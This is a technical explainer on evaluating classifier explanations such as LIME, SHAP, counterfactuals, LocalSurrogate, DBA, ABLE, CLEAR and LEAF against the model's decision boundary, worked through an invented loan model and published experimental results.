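# Judging explanations of a classifier by its decision boundary and its uncertain cases

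## Classifiers, decision boundaries and explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse. Most classifiers learn their rule from past cases, and the rule is often too complicated for people to understand directly. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, which are short descriptions of the features that mattered to a decision or the changes that would have altered it. An explanation can be wrong about the model, so someone has to check it against what the model does on particular inputs. Researchers disagree about which inputs to choose, and understanding why requires knowing how a classifier gets from an input to a decision.

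### From a score to a decision

Many two-class models compute a number first and decide afterwards. Take an invented lender, whose model is far simpler than a real bank's. It uses two facts about an applicant, annual income a and existing debt b, each in units of £10,000, and computes a score

z = 2a − b − 1.

A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

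The result, p, is the predicted probability that the applicant will repay. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the same step for neural networks with two classes and calls the raw score the logit. Finally, the lender applies a decision threshold, granting the loan when p is at least 0.5.

Since p equals 0.5 exactly when z equals 0, the decision changes along the line 2a − b = 1, which is the model's decision boundary. With more features the line becomes a surface, and in a more complex model the surface can fold back on itself or split into separate pieces. The boundary also depends on the threshold, which is 0.5 here. If the lender required p ≥ 0.7 instead, the boundary would shift to z ≈ 0.85, and an applicant with p = 0.5 would fall some distance inside the refused region.

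Two applicants show the range.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income a | 1 | 3 |
| Debt b | 0.9 | 1 |
| Score z | 0.1 | 4 |
| Predicted probability p | 0.525 | 0.982 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.045 | 1.79 |

Applicants A and B both get the loan. Their distances from the boundary come from the usual formula for a point and a line, |z|/√(2² + 1²) = |z|/√5. Another £1,000 of debt would bring A down to the line, while B could take on £40,000 more before reaching it. A is an uncertain case, meaning an input with intermediate class probabilities. The range that counts as intermediate is a choice, and 0.4 to 0.6 is a common-sense band for two classes. In this model, the probability falls steadily as an applicant nears the boundary from the approved side, because probability and distance both depend only on z. This need not hold in other models.

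Another £1,000 of income raises A's probability by about five percentage points but B's by only about a third of a point, because the model's output flattens near 0 and 1. This flattening is called saturation.

The arithmetic does not guarantee that p is correct. A classifier is calibrated when its predictions come true as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives 0.8 turn out positive (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). If the lender's classifier is calibrated, about 52.5% of the applicants with A's probability will repay. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were often poorly calibrated. On a standard set of small images, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident.

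As of 2026, whether it helps to correct a classifier's probabilities after training depends on the kind of model. Berta and colleagues tried dozens of correction methods on nearly 2,000 pairings of a model with a dataset. The corrections clearly helped image classifiers. For classical models on two-class tabular data, which include most loan models, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities alone.

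A correction of this sort can change every probability without changing any decision. Temperature scaling, the method that worked best for Guo and colleagues on most of their datasets, divides all the scores by one constant. With a constant of 2, B's probability would drop from 0.982 to 0.881 and A's from 0.525 to 0.512, but the line z = 0 would not move.

### What a probability near one half can mean

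Even if the lender's probabilities are well calibrated, A's 0.525 could arise in two ways. The lender may have records of thousands of people with A's income and debt, about half of whom repaid. Or it may have records of almost nobody like A, in which case the figure is close to a guess.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from classes that overlap in the data. For example, nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however much they know about it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it.

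The predicted probability does not distinguish ignorance of the underlying chances from knowledge of them, because it averages over their possible values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this in a short derivation. Let α be a coin's chance of landing heads. If one knows nothing about the coin and treats every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the predicted chance of heads is the average of α, which is 1/2. If one knows for certain that the coin is fair, the predicted chance is also 1/2.

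Separating ambiguity from a lack of data takes more than p, usually several models instead of one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives an example with two crescent-shaped classes of points and a square in the middle from which the researchers removed all the training data. They trained several versions of a small network and split the total uncertainty at each point into the average uncertainty of the individual models and the disagreement between them. Roughly, the first part was large where the crescents overlapped and the second where data were scarce. The split was clearest with the method that needed the most computation, which draws many plausible settings of the network's weights. An approximation that needed less computation attributed the uncertainty in the empty square to ambiguity, so the result depends on the method used.

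Extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and more data can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often call the first irreducible and the second reducible. For example, a lender who also asked how long applicants had held their jobs might find that A's group splits into people who nearly always repay and people who seldom do. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about extra measurements in general. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much more data one collects of the kind the model is used on, but that a single observation from a different source removes it.

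The data largely determine the boundary's position where it passes through many ambiguous cases, but in a region without data, its position depends more on the choice of model and on chance in training. A perfectly accurate explanation of A's case would describe the model equally well in both situations, but it would reveal little about who repays loans if the boundary near A ran through a region without data.

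### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, now one of the most widely used methods of this kind. For a given input, SHAP takes the difference between the model's output and its average output and divides it among the features. In general, a feature's contribution is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. For a linear score with independent features, the contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

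Suppose the lender's average applicant has a = 2 and b = 1, and so a score of 2, which is the starting value. For B, income contributes 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and debt contributes nothing, so the score is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. For A, income contributes −2 and debt contributes +0.1, so the score is 2 − 2 + 0.1 = 0.1. These sums match the scores exactly, but an applicant who received only the two contributions, without the starting value, could not tell that A had got the loan or how narrowly.

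A counterfactual explanation supplies that information. It is a version of the input, ideally changed as little as possible, that receives a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They want people to receive such statements after favourable decisions too, such as those for A and B. The nearest point on the boundary to A is a = 0.96, b = 0.92, which is £400 less income and £200 more debt. Any further change in that direction means refusal. The nearest point to B is a = 1.4, b = 1.8. Other counterfactuals are possible, such as changing debt alone. Wachter and colleagues note that the closest counterfactual is not always the most useful, since people can change some facts about themselves more easily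 than others.

Recipients tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 would secure a loan. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is older. Both assumptions can fail with the jagged boundary of a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees. With a straight boundary like the invented lender's, an applicant who raises her income or cuts her debt by more than the suggested amount will always still be approved.

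The third kind of explanation, a local surrogate, replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. The best-known method is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which has three steps.

1. **Sample.** LIME generates many variants of the input and records the model's output for each. For a text it deletes words at random; for an image it greys out patches. For tabular data, the standard software draws new rows from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the input of interest lies.
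2. **Weight.** Each variant u gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x, namely exp(−D(x, u)²/σ²). The width σ sets how fast the weights fall off, and so what counts as local.
3. **Fit.** LIME looks for the simple model g, usually linear with few features, that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ weight(u) × (f(u) − g(u))², where f is the original model's output. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

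For the lender's model, a very narrow σ gives coefficients of about 0.50 for income and −0.25 for debt around A, and about 0.035 and −0.018 around B. The ratio is the same, but B's coefficients are about fourteen times smaller because LIME normally fits the probability, and B's probability is saturated. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses the option of fitting the score z instead, which gives coefficients of 2 and −1 for both applicants. However, these coefficients describe changes in a logit, which is less directly related to the decision than a probability is.

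The width of the neighbourhood matters a great deal when the model is curved. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a single wavy score curve, all centred on the same point, and the lines sloped upward or downward depending on the range they covered. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, saw the same reversal in a small neural network, where the coefficient of one feature went from positive to negative as they shrank the neighbourhood around one input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that a surrogate built with LIME's default settings can also miss the part of the boundary nearest the input.

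### Comparing an explanation with the model

A single explanation may rule out very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model could plausibly behave. By that standard, a counterfactual is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. Both become informative if one already knows the model is simple, for example a tree of limited depth. Without such knowledge, one has to try an explanation on other inputs to learn whether it holds for them too.

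Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's predictions agree with the model's own outputs on a stated set of inputs. It compares the explanation with the model, not with the correct answers, so a faithful explanation of a bad loan model reproduces its bad decisions. A related concept, simulatability, is how well a person can predict the model's outputs, with or without an explanation.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the "stated set of inputs", because the same explanation can be accurate on one set and inaccurate on another. For example, "it approves everyone" is a worthless explanation of the lender's model, but it agrees with the model at every point within half a unit (£5,000) of B. Within the same distance of A, it is wrong at about 44% of points, because the boundary cuts that circle nearly in half.

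In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a handful of explained cases from which people could judge a whole model. Their procedure picks cases that together cover as many of the important features as possible, without considering distance from the decision boundary. In their experiment, crowd workers identified the better of two classifiers more often from these cases than from random ones.

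Some researchers would now test explanations at the decision boundary, on cases with intermediate probabilities, because errors in an explanation show up there first. Others reply that explanations are least stable there, that such cases are few, and that a probability threshold does not reliably find them. Another proposal is to test explanations on the full range of inputs the model receives in use.

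## The case for explaining the decision boundary

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on the decision boundary and ignore the probabilities. They give four reasons. First, developers usually optimise classifiers for correct decisions rather than good probability estimates. Second, the probabilities are often uncalibrated, which makes them hard to interpret. Third, people have to live with the decision rather than the probability. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut their estimated chance of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision. Fourth, a probability can combine the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary, so an explanation of it may not describe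 any of them accurately.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Logistic regression and most neural networks learn by minimising a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, so the claim that training neglects probabilities is only partly true. Poor calibration is as much a reason to correct the probabilities as to ignore them.

The mortgage argument is stronger, as the invented lender shows. Suppose the lender applies temperature scaling with a constant of 2, which changes no decision. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME's income coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.25 for applicant A and rises from 0.035 to 0.105 for applicant B. Yet the changes that would make either applicant lose the loan stay the same, and so would an explanation of the boundary.

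### LocalSurrogate

Laugel and colleagues had already proposed an explanation method based on the decision boundary in 2018. They thought LIME missed the nearest stretch of boundary because it draws much the same sample for every input and only changes the weights. Features that matter across the whole dataset then obscure those that matter locally. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, LIME's lines for three scattered points had similar slopes, although the boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

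Their method, LocalSurrogate, has four steps.

1. **Find the boundary.** It draws random points in a growing sphere around the input until one of them receives the other decision.
2. **Sample.** It draws new points uniformly from a second sphere, centred on the point it has just found, so that the sample contains both classes.
3. **Label.** It runs the model on each new point.
4. **Fit.** It trains a simple model, usually linear, on the labelled points. The coefficients are the explanation.

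For applicant B, the search would end near a = 1.4, b = 1.8. A linear fit to the probabilities in a small sphere around that point gives coefficients of about 0.50 for income and −0.25 for debt, the same as for A, because saturation no longer shrinks them. The lender would have to report B's much greater distance from the boundary separately.

To score the result, Laugel and colleagues defined Local Fidelity:

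LocalFid(x, s) = Acc(f, s), computed over points drawn uniformly within a distance r of x.

Here x is the input, s the surrogate and f the model. Acc measures agreement, for which they used the AUC. In the lender's case, this is the chance that the surrogate scores a random approved point above a random refused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sphere is centred on the input, not the boundary point, so the test does not simply reuse LocalSurrogate's own sample.

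Laugel (2020), in the thesis *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, gives two reasons for choosing AUC over the more usual R², the share of variance that a fit explains. R² rises automatically with the number of features, and it measures how well the surrogate matches the probabilities, although the direction in which the class changes is what matters. The radius r is harder to choose, because the sphere contains no boundary if r is too small, and the score describes the model's global behaviour if r is too large.

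The 2018 experiments used random forests of 200 trees on four public datasets, with numerical features only, and a random forest on the half-moons. The radius was 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest case. "Narrowed LIME" in the table is LIME with the kernel width that worked best on each dataset.

| Dataset | LIME | Narrowed LIME | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
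| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel did nearly as well as LocalSurrogate on the half-moons but barely helped on the other datasets. LocalSurrogate's scores also varied less from case to case than LIME's, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 0.21 on the credit data. It is unclear which credit data these were, because the 2018 paper names a set of credit-card defaults, while the thesis gives identical figures for the German Credit data.

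In the thesis, Laugel used a linear regression on the model's confidence scores as the surrogate, to keep the comparison with LIME fair. This suggests that the improvement came from moving the sample to the boundary, not from discarding the probabilities. The result supports looking at the boundary, but not the stricter view that probabilities should play no part.

In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), three of whom helped create LocalSurrogate, point out two of its limits. It is unclear how large the sampling sphere should be, and a single boundary point may not be enough where the boundary lies close in several directions. The thesis illustrates the problem of scale on the half-moons. To reach a Local Fidelity of at least 0.95 over a very wide neighbourhood, the surrogate had to be a decision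 tree with 31 nodes. As the neighbourhood shrank, 19 nodes were enough, then 7, and finally a straight line. At this smallest scale, the explanation points the same way as the nearest counterfactual, so Laugel describes counterfactuals as the most local kind of surrogate.

The nearest boundary can also be an artifact of training. Some classifiers create small pockets where no nearby training case supports their decision. Laugel chose inputs close to such pockets and ran the growing-sphere search on them. Only 59% of the points it found on the credit data, and 30% on the news data, belonged to a region containing a correctly classified training case of the same class. For a rule-based search that looked further from the input, the figures were 100% and 77%. A surrogate fitted at the edge of a pocket may describe the model faithfully, but it would be a poor basis for a loan applicant's plans.

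### DBA, for tables and images

Vlassopoulos and colleagues' own method, DBA (for "decision boundary approximation"), takes the opposite-class training points nearest to the input and searches for the boundary along the straight line to each. For B, one of these points might be a refused applicant with a = 1 and b = 2. The midpoint between the two, a = 2 and b = 1.5, is still on the approved side, so the search moves to the half of the line nearer the refused applicant. The next midpoint (1.5, 1.75) is approved and the one after that (1.25, 1.875) is refused. Repeated halving closes in on a = 1.4, b = 1.8. DBA does this for every selected training point and keeps the boundary point closest to the input.

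DBA then samples on both sides of the boundary point. For each feature, it makes two copies of the point, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered, and it draws random weighted averages of all the copies. LocalSurrogate instead fills a sphere evenly, which takes exponentially more points as the number of features grows. DBA labels its sample with the model's decisions and fits a logistic regression, whose coefficients give the direction of the smallest change that would flip the decision. It tries several sizes of sample region and keeps the one whose explanation reaches the boundary soonest.

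Images need more preparation because pixel-by-pixel distances between them mean little. If a flower moves slightly within the frame, many pixels change but the image looks nearly the same to a viewer. DBA therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from them. DBA then searches and samples in this compressed space. The user labels some images with attributes such as "smiling", and DBA expresses the surrogate in those attributes. The method depends on the classifier giving the rebuilt image the same class as the original, which it did for 90% of the test images in the main experiment. Vlassopoulos and colleagues explained only images that met this condition.

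For that experiment, they generated pictures of artificial irises, because real photographs come with no known correct explanation. Five numbers determined each picture: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belonged to class A if it met two conditions:

- 0.33 × (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5
- 0.33 × (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

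A neural network trained on the pictures classified new ones with 98.75% accuracy, so its boundary must have been close to these two rules. The question was whether an explanation could recover the rules.

On 50 test images, DBA's surrogate gave the same class as the network for 97.0% of DBA's sample points. A variant of LIME, using the same compressed images and attributes, explained 21.7% of the variance in the network's class probabilities on its own sample. As Vlassopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, these figures are not comparable, because one counts matching classes and the other is an R² for probabilities on different points. Two other results are directly comparable, and DBA did better on both. Following its explanation from the input led to the boundary after an average distance of 0.6, against 1.0 for the LIME variant. Its coefficients had a cosine similarity of 0.925 to the better-matching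 true rule, against 0.719 (1 means identical directions). The cosine similarity is the better evidence, because DBA is tuned to make the distance short.

On celebrity photographs, where the network had to separate smiling women from everyone else, the two methods nearly tied, with distances of 2.0 and 2.1. Both also showed that the network improperly relied on blurriness and open mouths. The LIME variant explained only 32.7% of the variance in the probabilities, so a surrogate can fit them poorly and still point towards the boundary.

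An explanation can also fit a classifier's probabilities well without helping someone change a decision. MAPLE, another local surrogate method, fitted a random forest's probabilities on breast cancer data with an R² of 84.4%, but for 29.3% of the cases, moving in the direction of its explanation never reached the boundary. The failure rate was 2.2% for LIME and zero for DBA. Vlassopoulos and colleagues do not treat this as a defect in the other methods, because those methods are meant to approximate the probabilities around the input.

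The choice can even reverse a feature's apparent effect. For one patient in a heart disease dataset, DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence on the probability of disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Both could be right, since DBA describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient. Disagreement this large may be unusual, because the average distances to the boundary on that dataset were similar (1.18 for DBA and 1.30 for LIME).

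### Bracketing the boundary

LocalSurrogate and DBA are early methods. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a newer one, *ABLE*, on eighteen neural networks, three for each of six tabular datasets. ABLE creates 150 neighbours of the input by adding a little random noise. From each neighbour it runs an adversarial attack, searching for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. It then runs a second attack from the new point back to the original class, which gives a pair of points close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the explanation.

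A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks. The version with the highest average R² reached 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best of three newer LIME variants. The largest gap was on forest-cover data with a plain neural network, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. LIME did better than ABLE for one of the networks trained on census income data, scoring 0.946 against 0.874.

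ABLE's explanations were only slightly more stable. After a small change to the input, the overlap between the old and new lists of the five most important features averaged between 0.90 and 0.93 for ABLE's four versions, 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for a LIME variant designed for stability. Most versions of ABLE need access to the model's gradients. The one that uses only the model's outputs had an average fidelity of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took a fraction of a second.

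The fidelity scores are weak evidence for explaining the decision boundary. Khadka and colleagues measured how well each surrogate reproduced the network's probabilities near the input, which Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider irrelevant. Khadka and colleagues also tested each method on points from its own sampling procedure. ABLE's points lay within a radius of 0.2 around the input, whereas LIME normally samples across the whole dataset, so some of ABLE's lead may come from an easier test.

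A method can also improve on LIME's fidelity without using the decision boundary. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared LIME with LEMON, which keeps the linear surrogate but samples directly from a ball around the input. LEMON's error was 47% lower on average. Their own method, which samples the same way but fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces, had an error 65% lower than LIME's. LIME's error therefore comes partly from sampling too widely and partly from fitting a linear surrogate to a curved model.

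Centring the sample on the boundary also doesn't help much if the sample is too wide. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on the half-moons and chose 50 points at which its probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to a sample that covered much of the dataset. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole sample, but 0.1094 in the immediate surroundings of the point, which the surrogate was supposed to explain.

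### Decisions that use the probability itself

Vlassopoulos and colleagues' rule suits a lender that only approves or rejects applicants, but not one that sets an interest rate for each. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and there are no other costs, the lender breaks even at a rate of 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of repayment. That is about 90% for A and 1.8% for B, although both are on the same side of the boundary. A surrogate trained only on the model's decisions cannot capture this difference because, as Burger notes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. If B asks why the rate is not 1%, the lender has to explain the probability.

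Hospital triage raises the same problem when staff see patients in order of predicted risk. Any change in a patient's predicted risk may move them up or down the queue, even if it crosses no threshold. Calibration matters in pricing too, because a lender with miscalibrated probabilities will charge the wrong rates.

The boundary position can accommodate some of these cases. A lender with three fixed interest rates has a boundary between each rate and the next, and LocalSurrogate or DBA could explain any of them. If the lender sets a separate rate for every probability, there is no particular boundary to explain. Poyiadzi and colleagues also doubt that one kind of explanation can serve both a refused customer, who may want to know how they differ from similar people who got credit, and a regulator looking for discrimination by the same model. Requiring explanations to depend "solely" on the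 boundary is therefore a good rule for people who receive a yes or a no, but too narrow for classifiers in general.

### Copying and gaming the model

A precise account of the boundary also helps people copy a model or trick it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack that used counterfactuals to copy a model trained on census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy's predictions matched the original's about 93% of the time, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Another attack requests a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual, which yields points on both sides of the boundary, much as ABLE's paired attacks do.

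Attackers do not always have such good access. *RECAST* (2026) considers an outsider who has a fixed collection of counterfactuals, all from one side of the boundary, and cannot query the model further. These counterfactuals do not determine where the boundary is, partly because they may overshoot it. Copying a model can also have innocent uses. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that applicants could use a reconstructed model to estimate their chances without formally applying, which might affect their credit score.

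In *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study gaming, in which people misreport facts about themselves to get a favourable decision. They consider a lender that explains its model by publishing anonymised past applications with their outcomes. If applicants can get away with small lies but not large ones, only those near the boundary can gain by lying. They therefore propose margin-distancing, in which the lender publishes only examples whose scores are more than a chosen distance from the boundary.

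Their simplest case has one feature between 0 and 1 and an unknown threshold, above which the lender approves. Applicants at first consider every threshold equally likely. Let x⁻ be the highest refused example that the lender has published and x⁺ the lowest approved one, so that the threshold must lie between them. An applicant whose true value x is also between them can raise their chance of approval by reporting a higher value x′. The gain is

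(min(x′, x⁺) − x)/(x⁺ − x⁻).

Suppose the applicant's true value is 0.49, but they could pass for 0.52. If the lender has published a refusal at 0.48 and an approval at 0.52, lying raises the applicant's estimated chance of approval by 0.03/0.04, or 75 percentage points. If the nearest published examples are at 0.3 and 0.7, lying raises that chance by only 0.03/0.4, or 7.5 points, which may not be worth the risk.

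With more features, withholding more examples can make applicants more certain, and Yan and Zhang construct cases in which it does. They also prove that withholding examples steadily reduces certainty for a simple family of linear models, under strong assumptions about the data and the applicants' prior beliefs. On real credit-card data with a linear model, average certainty fell quickly once the lender withheld a few of the examples nearest the boundary. With neural networks on another credit dataset, some applicants could still be almost sure of success if they knew exactly how the lender had trained its model.

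Margin-distancing rules out counterfactual explanations, because they always lie on the decision boundary. Yan and Zhang call them a "non-starter" where a lender must prevent gaming. Applicants near the boundary lose the most, since a small honest change might have been enough to get them approved. In Yan and Zhang's data, some groups lost more than others.

This objection applies much more to what a lender publishes than to how it tests its explanations. The lender's staff, or an auditor bound to secrecy, can generate thousands of boundary points and check an explanation against all of them without releasing any.

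## Scores that compare an explanation's boundary with the model's

An auditor with a supply of boundary points still needs a way to score an explanation against them. Suppose someone explains the invented lender's model with a different score,

z′ = a + b − 1.7,

and claims that applicants get the loan when z′ is at least 0. This explanation is false, since it counts debt in an applicant's favour. It nevertheless puts both applicants in the right class, because z′ is 0.2 for A and 2.3 for B.

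The mistake comes out when one asks what would change A's result. If income stays fixed, the explanation implies that debt must fall by 0.2 (£2,000) before A loses the loan. In the model, debt must rise by 0.1. The gap is the boundary error:

boundary error = |estimated change − actual change| = |−0.2 − 0.1| = 0.3.

For B, the explanation implies that debt must fall by 2.3, although B owes only 1, while the model requires a rise of 4.

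Class agreement can also catch the mistake near A, where the explanation gives the wrong class at about 39% of the points within half a unit. It can't do so near B because the explanation gives the right class at every point within that distance. The boundary error for debt is large for both applicants and, unlike Local Fidelity, doesn't require a radius.

### CLEAR: one feature at a time

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built an explanation method called CLEAR around this comparison. CLEAR produces an equation and reports how far the equation's boundary is from the model's.

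1. **Search.** Starting from the input, CLEAR changes one feature in regular steps, with the others fixed, until the model's decision changes. This gives the actual change for that feature.
2. **Sample.** It generates synthetic inputs, runs the model on them, and keeps about 200 that fill the space between the input and the far side of the boundary.
3. **Fit.** It fits a regression that passes through the input. The equation may include squares and products of features.
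4. **Compare.** It solves the equation for the value of each feature at which the probability reaches 0.5, and subtracts the actual change from the estimated one.

In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose was 0.537 on a rescaled axis. With blood pressure held at the patient's own value, CLEAR's equation put the boundary where

−0.31g² + 1.73g − 0.04 = 0.

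The root nearest the patient's value is about 0.025, which implies a change of −0.512. Searching the network directly gave a required change of −0.557, so the boundary error was 0.045.

CLEAR did worse on a patient with a probability of 0.72. Glucose had to fall to −1.08 to flip the decision, but the equation put the boundary at −0.72, an error of 0.37. A patient who lowered glucose only to −0.72 would have kept the same diagnosis. CLEAR takes the absolute value of the error, so it counts undershooting and overshooting the boundary equally.

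To score a method on many cases, White and d'Avila Garcez calculated the percentage of estimated changes with an error below 0.25. They left out any change that would take a feature beyond its range in the training data. To give LIME a better chance, they raised its number of synthetic points to 15,000 and tried several kernel widths. The table shows the percentage of changes with an error below 0.25.

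| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, with boundary points added to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris flowers | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit-card default | 12 | 39 | 55 |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 54 | 81 |

The last column overstates CLEAR's performance, because CLEAR fitted its regression to the same boundary points later used to test it, giving each point ten times the normal weight. The middle column is better evidence, and CLEAR's scores there are still 42 percentage points higher than LIME's on average.

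The problem with the false loan explanation also appeared in the experiments on real data. On the credit data, LIME's equations put more than 94% of cases in the right class, but only 12% of the changes they implied were close enough. In one run on the census data, CLEAR's own regressions had an average R² of 0.97 and agreed with the model on the class of 98% of cases, but only 59% of their estimated changes were close enough.

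One could object that LIME was never meant to estimate such changes. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that a satisfactory explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, a requirement they take from the philosopher James Woodward. That reply is good if people use LIME's coefficients as advice, but weaker if they only want to know which features the model responds to near the input. However, on the credit data LIME's estimate of the probability was off by eight percentage points at the input itself, so it also failed at its own aim of approximating the model near the input.

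The fixed threshold of 0.25 makes the test easier to pass for uncertain cases. If an applicant is 0.1 from the boundary along some feature, an explanation that gives the right distance in the wrong direction has an error of 0.2 and passes. Dividing the error by the actual change would prevent this. The glucose error would then be 8%, and the false explanation's error for A's debt would be 300%.

CLEAR's equations can include interactions between features, but its test changes only one feature at a time and can miss them. Suppose the lender's real score had an extra term, −5(a − 1)(b − 0.9). The term is zero whenever income or debt equals A's, so it doesn't affect any single-feature change for A, and an explanation without it gets a perfect score. But the term would lower the score of an applicant with a = 1.2 and b = 1.2 from z = 0.2 to z = −0.1, and the applicant would lose the loan. White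 and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding counterfactuals that change several features, but they did not test this.

Changing one feature alone can also produce inputs that rarely occur. In a standard breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger varied the two independently, 66% of the resulting points fell in regions with little data, compared with 12% when the variation preserved the correlation. CLEAR's feasibility check would not catch such points, because it checks each feature's range separately.

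### LEAF: following the explanation

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, start from the explanation's boundary instead of the model's. Their software, LEAF, uses the explanation to move the input onto that boundary, then checks whether the changed input also lies on the model's boundary. They call the resulting score prescriptivity.

Let the explanation be a linear function g(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and let f(x) be the model's probability. The nearest point at which the explanation predicts a probability of ½ is

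x′ = x + (½ − g(x)) w/‖w‖².

(The formula printed in the paper changes each feature by (½ − g(x))/wᵢ. That is correct when one feature moves alone, but it overshoots when several move together.) With a threshold of ½, the score is

prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − 2|f(x′) − ½|).

It equals 1 if x′ is exactly on the model's boundary and 0 if the model is certain of either class there.

Amparore and colleagues illustrate prescriptivity with a fictional patient, a 49-year-old woman who smokes. A neural network gave her a heart-risk score of 0.81. They took the three most important features from a SHAP explanation, converted their contributions into a linear function, and used it to change the features' values. Systolic blood pressure, for example, went from 235 to 125.5. The network's output fell to about 0.49, just below the threshold, which gives a prescriptivity of about 0.98. They chose this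 patient because the explanation worked well for her.

The test covered 100 cases for each of six kinds of classifier, all trained to predict drug consumption from personality traits. SHAP's explanations had high prescriptivity for linear and logistic classifiers, even with few features, and did moderately well for random forests. LIME needed more features to do as well. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks and support vector machines, both methods scored poorly regardless of the number of features. Those three classifiers were also the most accurate, at 83% to 93%, while the linear and logistic ones, whose explanations scored best, were only about 59% accurate.

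Prescriptivity and fidelity can also rank explanations differently. For one case in the same dataset, LIME's explanation agreed better with a random forest in the surrounding neighbourhood, scoring 0.76 against 0.38 for SHAP, but SHAP's explanation led closer to the boundary.

An explanation can be wrong and still have a good landing point, as the false loan explanation shows. The nearest point to A at which z′ = 0 is a = 0.9, b = 0.8. The model's score there is 2(0.9) − 0.8 − 1 = 0, so the point is exactly on the model's boundary. The cut in debt moved A away from refusal, but the cut in income moved it toward refusal by a larger amount.

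| False explanation, z′ = a + b − 1.7 | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Correct | Correct |
| Boundary error for income | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Boundary error for debt | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Prescriptivity | 1.00 | 0.11 |

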